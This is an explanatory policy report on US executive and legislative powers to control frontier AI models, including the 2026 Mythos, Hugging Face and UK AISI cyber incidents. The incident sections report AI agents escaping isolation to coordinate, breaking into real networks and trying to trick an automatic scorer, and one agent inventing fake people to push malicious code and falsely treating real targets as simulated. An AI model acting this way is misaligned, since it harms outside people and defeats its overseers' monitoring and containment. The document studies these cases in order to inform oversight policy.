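# Binding and executive-led government controls on frontier AI for national security

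## Binding rules, voluntary commitments and who can issue them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, governments have tried to limit the risks of these models through testing agreements with developers, export rules, executive orders and statutes. Cybersecurity became a leading concern in April 2026, when the US developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software flaws. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, cites reports that Mythos found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Ball and Frazier report in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the UK government's AI Security Institute found Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a task that takes people about 20 hours.

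Anthropic withheld Mythos from the general public but shared it with selected private organisations and, after talks with the White House, with the federal government. If the company had instead put the model on sale to the public, what could the US government have ordered it to do, and on what authority?

Government controls on frontier AI differ in whether they bind the developer and in which branch of government made them, two distinctions that public debate tends to run together. A binding control is a legal requirement on a developer, backed by a penalty or an enforceable order. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to a government that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it. Executive action is any step that a president, department or agency takes without a new law, whether or not it binds companies. Legislation comes from Congress or another lawmaking body. Executive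 action and legislation each include both binding and voluntary controls.

| | Made by the executive | Made by the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | The US Commerce Department's June 2026 letter ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models | The European Union's AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| **Voluntary** | The framework for testing models before release under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 | Agreements between the US government and industry under Title VII of the Defense Production Act |

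The columns overlap because a statute can leave the decision to the executive. Lawyers call this delegated authority. In the case of the Commerce Department's letter, Congress granted the power in a general law, and the department chose the company, the models and the date.

The line between the rows is clearer in law than in practice. The June 2 order directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models before customers have it, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Another law firm, Fenwick, notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the order rules out mandatory licensing, sets no penalty for developers that stay out and gives no one authority to delay a release. It adds that a company that refuses may lose business, because the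 federal government is a large customer for these systems. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that once export controls had forced Anthropic's models off the market, the framework became a form of licensing that was voluntary in name only. A company that refuses still breaks no rule, and no court could make it take part, but how free it is to refuse depends on what else the government can do to it.

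A single law can also combine binding and voluntary controls. The Secure AI Development Act, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would make government testing of the most advanced models mandatory and the reporting of safety incidents voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

### Where an executive order gets its force

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives the president a general power to issue one, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a Congressional Research Service guide. An order has legal effect only if it draws on a power the president already has. That power may come from a statute or from Article II of the Constitution, which covers matters such as command of the armed forces and the conduct of foreign affairs.

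Most domestic presidential orders rely at least partly on a statute. In April 2020, for instance, President Trump used the Defense Production Act to direct the Secretary of Agriculture to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. A presidential order without authority from a statute or the Constitution is not legally binding, even when it concerns foreign affairs. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a presidential memorandum meant to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice.

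Executive orders are also easy to undo, since a later president can revoke them. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to require testing of AI models, and President Trump rescinded it in 2025.

The leading case on the limits of presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the nation's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes.

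Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurring one by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts into three categories according to their relation to Congress:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. Presidential power is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the act carries a heavy burden.
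2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress has no say over the subject.

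Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had passed three laws on how the government could take control of private property in such cases, and Truman had used none of them. The government's lawyers also argued from the president's role as commander in chief. Jackson replied that this role gave the president command of the armed forces but did not extend to the country's industries. He suspected that the framers of the Constitution had foreseen that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". The Supreme Court has since said that cases fall along a spectrum between his categories.

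Under this scheme, a president who told a developer to hold back a dangerous model without statutory authority would be in the second category at best. An instruction under export-control law could arguably fall in the first, depending on how far the statute reaches. New legislation could also narrow what a president may do alone. If Congress wrote a detailed procedure for blocking models, a president who used a different one would risk falling into the third category, as Truman did.

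### The statutes that delegate power

Four bodies of law recur in the disputes over frontier models.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of sensitive goods and technology. Its deemed-export rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, so a control can apply to a developer's own foreign staff. The department can also send one company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for a stated export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that new regulations normally go through. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), considers this the most likely basis for the June letter to Anthropic. He thinks the law best fits model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run it. He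 finds it much less clear that a foreign customer's use of a model over the internet is an export.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president influence over industry for national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and give them priority, Title III covers loans, purchases and other financial incentives, and Title VII includes voluntary agreements with industry. Title VII also contains a power to gather information from companies, which Ball and Frazier regard as the closest the Act comes to a basis for compulsory testing. They doubt that this basis would hold up, because the power is usually used to find weak points in supply chains, for example by inspecting a firm's books and premises, and forcing a company to disclose a model does not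 fit that purpose neatly.

Most of the act is also temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap funding bill, moves the act's expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026, after which Congress would have to renew it again. A few provisions have no expiry date, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the section on voluntary agreements (50 U.S.C. 4558) among them.

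The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, lets a president block or regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, so the act is poorly suited to controlling an American company that sells to American customers. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in February 2026, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) recounts. Six justices agreed on that result but split over the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts and two others applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for executive action of great economic or political significance. Justice Kagan and two others thought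 the ordinary meaning of the text was enough. The case concerned only tariffs, but either approach would make it harder to find a power over AI models in an old statute that never mentions them. Ball and Frazier readily dismissed both IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934 as grounds for mandatory review of models.

Under procurement law, a department can set conditions on its contracts or exclude a supplier, but officials cannot forbid the release of a model. Early in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the Defense Department's use of its models. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called the decision unprecedented. Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still contesting it in court in June.

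The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) covers other possible powers in eleven sections. It deliberately errs on the side of including too much, and warns that some of these powers are unlikely to be used and that others would face serious legal challenges.

The Constitution also limits both branches. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that a restriction on releasing a model openly or offering online access to it would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. US courts treat such rules with particular suspicion. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A statute would settle whether the executive has authority to act, but it would not resolve this constitutional objection.

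### How a bill becomes law

A bill becomes federal law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. The process can be quick when the parties agree. The Senate passed a stopgap funding bill by 90 votes to 6 on August 8, 2026, and the House cleared it by 370 to 48 on September 1, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The president signed it the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

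The Senate filibuster is the main obstacle to contested bills. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 can prevent a final vote. Nominations and budget measures need only a simple majority. In September 2026 the Democratic minority blocked a House-passed bill on data centres and energy costs (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*).

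Greene (2026) writes in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027. Even if all of them backed an AI bill, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Democrats are divided over whether to change the filibuster rule. Independent Voter News (2026) notes in *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* that President Trump's veto could make even a sweeping reform ineffective until 2029.

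The Senate can skip most of this procedure by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. On September 29, 2026, Warner sought unanimous consent for another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it, according to Warner's office, as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

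### Types of control

Six kinds of control recur in orders, bills and company proposals. They differ in how much they let a government do, and most can be either binding or voluntary.

- Incident reporting: a developer tells the government when a model has caused harm or come close to it. This includes harm by an agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a computer or a network. The government learns of the problem afterwards.
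- Pre-release access: government testers examine a model before customers get it. In the United States this work falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Ball and Frazier suggest a window of two or three weeks. Access alone gives the testers no power to stop a release.
- Outside audit: an independent body checks a developer's safety claims and procedures. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, wants the largest companies to submit to such audits and the federal government to accredit private organisations, since it cannot verify every model itself.
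- Licensing: a developer needs permission before it releases or exports a model. If the agency does nothing, the model stays where it is.
- A power to block release: a developer may go ahead unless the government steps in, so delay favours the developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power of this kind in June 2026, for models that outside assessment had found to pose unacceptable risks. He also asked for safeguards against political favouritism, Rozenshtein notes.
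- An order to withdraw a model: the government acts after customers have begun to use it. The developer must be able to comply, and a bipartisan bill described in Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* would require companies to keep the ability to shut their models down at short notice. No such order can recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, from the people who already have a copy.

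## The intrusions of 2026 and what each government response could have reached

How much these controls could have helped in 2026 depends on who was acting and what stage the model had reached. In April, a developer withheld a finished model from the public. In July, AI agents attacked outsiders during two tests, one inside a company and one inside a government laboratory. From September, people with no ties to the leading developers used AI to attack organisations in several countries.

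### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic explained why it would not offer Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

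The same skill helps people repair software and break into it, so Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Project Glasswing began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In October it moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

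These counts come from the company that sells the model, but the 32-step attack that Mythos completed for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is independent evidence of its skill.

The concern in April was what attackers might do once they had such a model. Controls at the point of release suit that situation. The model was complete, it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or had chosen, and the public had no access to it. Government testers could have examined it, and an agency with licensing or blocking power could have kept it off the market. Anthropic did so voluntarily, but a competitor with an equally capable model might release it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months, and it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for a general release. A binding rule would have mattered most for those later companies.

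Such a rule would need to settle whether sharing a model with 50 chosen organisations counts as a release. It would also take effect late, after internal use had begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely as an agent, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The institute still wants tests before deployment, but would put more weight on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

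### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify whose system it was or which model ran it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with some safeguards reduced to measure their full capability.

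OpenAI then let in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

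OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting them. OpenAI had more data than METR but also more at stake. It chose which dates the investigators could examine and had the right to redact their report, although METR wrote that it had openly noted any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators did not assess the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so what the public knows about both comes mostly from the two companies.

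According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one production machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI also found that agents had entered four accounts on four other online services as part of the same attack.

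OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal system. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cyber test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. In early July, staff discovered that agents had taken over the internal system and shut it down. Testing resumed on July 7, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer worried about its own data. It found evidence against its own agents three days later.

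A review before public release would have missed the model that carried out most of the attack, which OpenAI described as a research prototype that was "never intended for public release". Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimated in a summary of the findings that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol publicly, but even a strict review of it would not have prevented the rest of the attack.

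A control would have had to cover training and internal testing to reach this case. Outside auditors who examined OpenAI's containment and monitoring in June might have found the weakness behind that month's alert. A reporting duty would also have applied, but a company cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. The government would have heard in June only if the duty covered near misses and OpenAI's staff had recognised one. According to The Decoder, METR wants a similar system in which companies systematically log cases of agent misbehaviour, and independent researchers ideally investigate the worst of them or review the company's findings. Courts can also act after a break-in, and in November California sued OpenAI over this one.

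While the attacker was still unknown to the public, sources told Axios that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). A ban would not have prevented this attack, since the models that carried it out belonged to OpenAI and ran on OpenAI's systems, but it might have slowed the defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

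### The UK test of Mythos 5

Days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI had its own incident while testing how well several models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. To see their full ability, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

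In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several cases had come close to causing it, because the outcome depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved, and it had no monitoring designed to watch this test in real time. A mistake in some runs also made the task appear impossible to finish within its limits. The agents' unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

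Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on October 23, the same day as AISI's second report. Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, but the problem was most marked in Mythos 5.

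XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because they were better trained or because they more often recognise that they are in a test. If the second explanation is right, a government that relies on testing before release will tend to approve models that behave worse in use than they did in testing.

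Mythos 5 already had users when AISI tested it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offered the model by invitation through Glasswing. In its June assessment, Anthropic had found the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. A government test in June might have revealed more than Anthropic's did, but it might also have caused the same incident a month earlier, because in this case the test itself exposed outsiders to the model.

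Rules for developers do not govern how a laboratory runs its tests. AISI's lapse was not the only one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside firm had set up a test environment wrongly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. If a law made such tests compulsory, laboratories would run more of them with safeguards off, so the law would also need to set security standards for testers. AISI has since begun to tighten its limits on internet access and introduce live monitoring.

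The incident also bears on voluntary testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* adds that Anthropic had paused some external cyber tests after the July incident. In the company's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor. Pausing may well have been prudent while laboratories fixed their security, but the public then had only the developer's figures, and AISI had no power to require its own tests.

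### Attackers with their own tools

In late September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that attackers connect software built for authorised security testing to a cheap open model, or to a commercial model through an illegal reseller. One such tool was reportedly behind a compromise at the European Commission.

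The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but doing so faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Faisal (2026) relays in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold for later activity.

Other countries saw similar trends. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure covers all unauthorised access, so it doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported.

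No developer or government laboratory was running these attacks, and the models were already in circulation. A reporting duty on developers would have produced little information, because developers cannot observe how someone uses an open-weight model on private hardware. Reports from victims, such as those in Japan, were the better source.

### The limits of release reviews and rules on leading developers

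| Control | Mythos Preview, April | Hugging Face, July | AISI's test, July | Autumn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reporting** | No incident to report | From July 20, or from June if near misses count | Yes, if the duty covers testers | By victims |
| **Pre-release access** | Yes | Not for the main model | Perhaps, if an earlier test had found the behaviour | Only before the weights are public |
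| **Outside audit** | Yes | Yes, if it covers internal testing | Yes, if it covers testers | No |
| **Licensing** | Yes | Only if a licence covers training or internal use | Perhaps, if an earlier test had found the behaviour | Only before the weights are public |
| **Power to block release** | Yes | No | Perhaps, if an earlier test had found the behaviour | Only before the weights are public |
| **Order to withdraw** | Yes, from the chosen partners | Only after the break-in | Only after the incident | Only for models that a company hosts |

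Pre-release access, the main idea in President Trump's June executive order, works best for a case like Mythos Preview. It does not cover harm that models cause during internal testing, before anyone proposes a release. Legislators could close that gap by tying duties to what a model can do, so that containment and monitoring rules would apply as soon as a developer trains a model with strong hacking skills. These rules would burden research as well as products. After the break-in, OpenAI tightened its own controls and accepted that its research would slow down.

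Attackers who use open-weight models are harder to reach. A government can stop a domestic developer from publishing weights, but it cannot control foreign developers or copies already in circulation. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Strict rules on the leading developers would therefore delay the spread of a given ability by months. Defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws, which was Anthropic's stated aim with Glasswing.

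Illegal resellers are a partial exception. They sell access to models that still run on a company's servers, so the company can cut them off, and a government could require it to check who its customers are.

### Patching and basic security

Governments can also improve the targets' security instead of restricting the models. The NCSC believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). After its own incident, AISI similarly advised organisations to be careful with code from outsiders, make security a board responsibility and require their suppliers to meet Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed standard for basic protection. These measures work equally well against closed models, open-weight models and human hackers.

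The difficulty is the amount of repair work. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that more than 100,000 software flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws, so defenders who can identify those flaws need to hurry with only a small fraction of the repairs. But because the total has doubled, that share now amounts to roughly 1,400 exploited flaws, up from about 700.

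Finding flaws has also outpaced fixing them. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The fixed flaws are about 4% of the total. Anthropic had written in June that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and a government could pay for this work without any new power over AI developers.

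Good practice has limits against the strongest models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used some previously unknown flaws for which no patch existed. On December 1 the NCSC warned of a "significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch within hours. Many organisations are far from that standard. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed and said it expected AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

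Defenders also need capable models. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, and Hugging Face's trouble with commercial safeguards is an example. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. A law that restricted access to the most capable models would need a similar exemption, granted quickly enough to help a victim during an attack.

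## Binding executive actions from 2023 to early 2026

The US executive branch applied older statutes to AI developers well before Mythos. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports on large training runs. In January 2025, his Commerce Department extended export controls to some model weights. A year later, the Trump administration used procurement law to exclude Anthropic from defence work after a dispute over what the military could do with the company's models.

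### Reports on large training runs

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to demand information from private companies, using the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act. These demands were binding because a court can punish wilful refusal with a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

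Until the department wrote its own definitions, the duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that limit would need about 11.6 days at full speed to reach the main threshold for models.

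A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about:

- training that was planned or under way, and the physical and cyber security around it
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The company needed no permission to train or release a model, and the government gained no power to stop it from doing either. But the reporting duty began with training, so it could have covered a research prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Even then, a report on the security of training might not have exposed weak containment during later tests.

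The order gave the department 90 days to start collecting reports. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any training above the threshold that they were doing or planned to do within six months. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the department's follow-up questions. The department took public comments until October 11 but never issued a final rule.

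President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The statute did not change, so a later president could try the same approach. Ball and Frazier's doubts about using Title VII to compel testing apply less strongly to the reporting duty, since asking companies for information is closer to the power's usual purpose. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the reports were useful, because the act generally keeps companies' answers confidential.

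### Model weights on the export control list

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The department issued it as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule.

The rule created a new category on the export control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending those weights to any other country would require a licence, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries. The control excluded open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, so a closed model would drop out of the control as open ones caught up. The rule's limits on advanced chips, which included caps on exports to particular countries,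 drew more attention.

The control applied to copies of a model's weights. A developer that kept the weights on its own servers in the United States could still have served foreign customers over the internet, because those customers receive only the model's answers. The control could therefore have slowed the spread of a model such as Mythos to foreign data centres, but it would not have restricted who could use the model.

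The Commerce Department announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In its press release, the department said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. Rozenshtein dates the rescission to Trump's return to office, almost four months before the department's announcement.

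The Biden administration had put the control into law within days and without Congress, and its successor dropped it just as easily. No developer ever had to apply for a licence under it. The rescission also left the list without a category for model weights. The Harvard Law Review points out that the department had no such category to rely on in June 2026, when it restricted two Anthropic models through a letter to the company.

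### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

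The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how the dispute developed. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

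Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's abilities but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.

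In a social media post on February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation came on March 3.

#### The two statutes

The department used two laws, so the litigation went to two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert one of these systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under Section 3252 in a federal trial court in California.

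Section 4713 of Title 41, enacted by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and bar subcontractors from using that supplier on the agency's work (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). Its definition of supply chain risk covers manipulation of a product by "any person", not only an adversary. Challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

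Both laws require the secretary to find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

#### The effect on contractors

Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic would have been much broader than either law. It would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Government lawyers later conceded that the ban had no basis in statute, but Hegseth did not withdraw it.

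The formal designation was narrower but still broad in practice. On March 5, the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. Trade associations told the California court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. The company estimated that full enforcement would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate.

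#### Each side's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations and could disable or alter Claude in the middle of one. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile" statements to the press. In court, Michael said that Anthropic had told the department at a December meeting to
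call the company in real time if it needed an exception to either restriction. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

Supporters of the government see the problem as one of control. After the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said military authority belonged to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The *America First Policy Institute's AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even without intending sabotage.

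Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with an operation. Once the department has a copy of Claude, the company cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The department must run its own security tests on a new version before anyone uses it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and its lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to behave in ways the department did not want. Tests may miss such hidden behaviour, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models whose workings are opaque. In the government's view, Anthropic differed from other developers because the department no longer trusted it.

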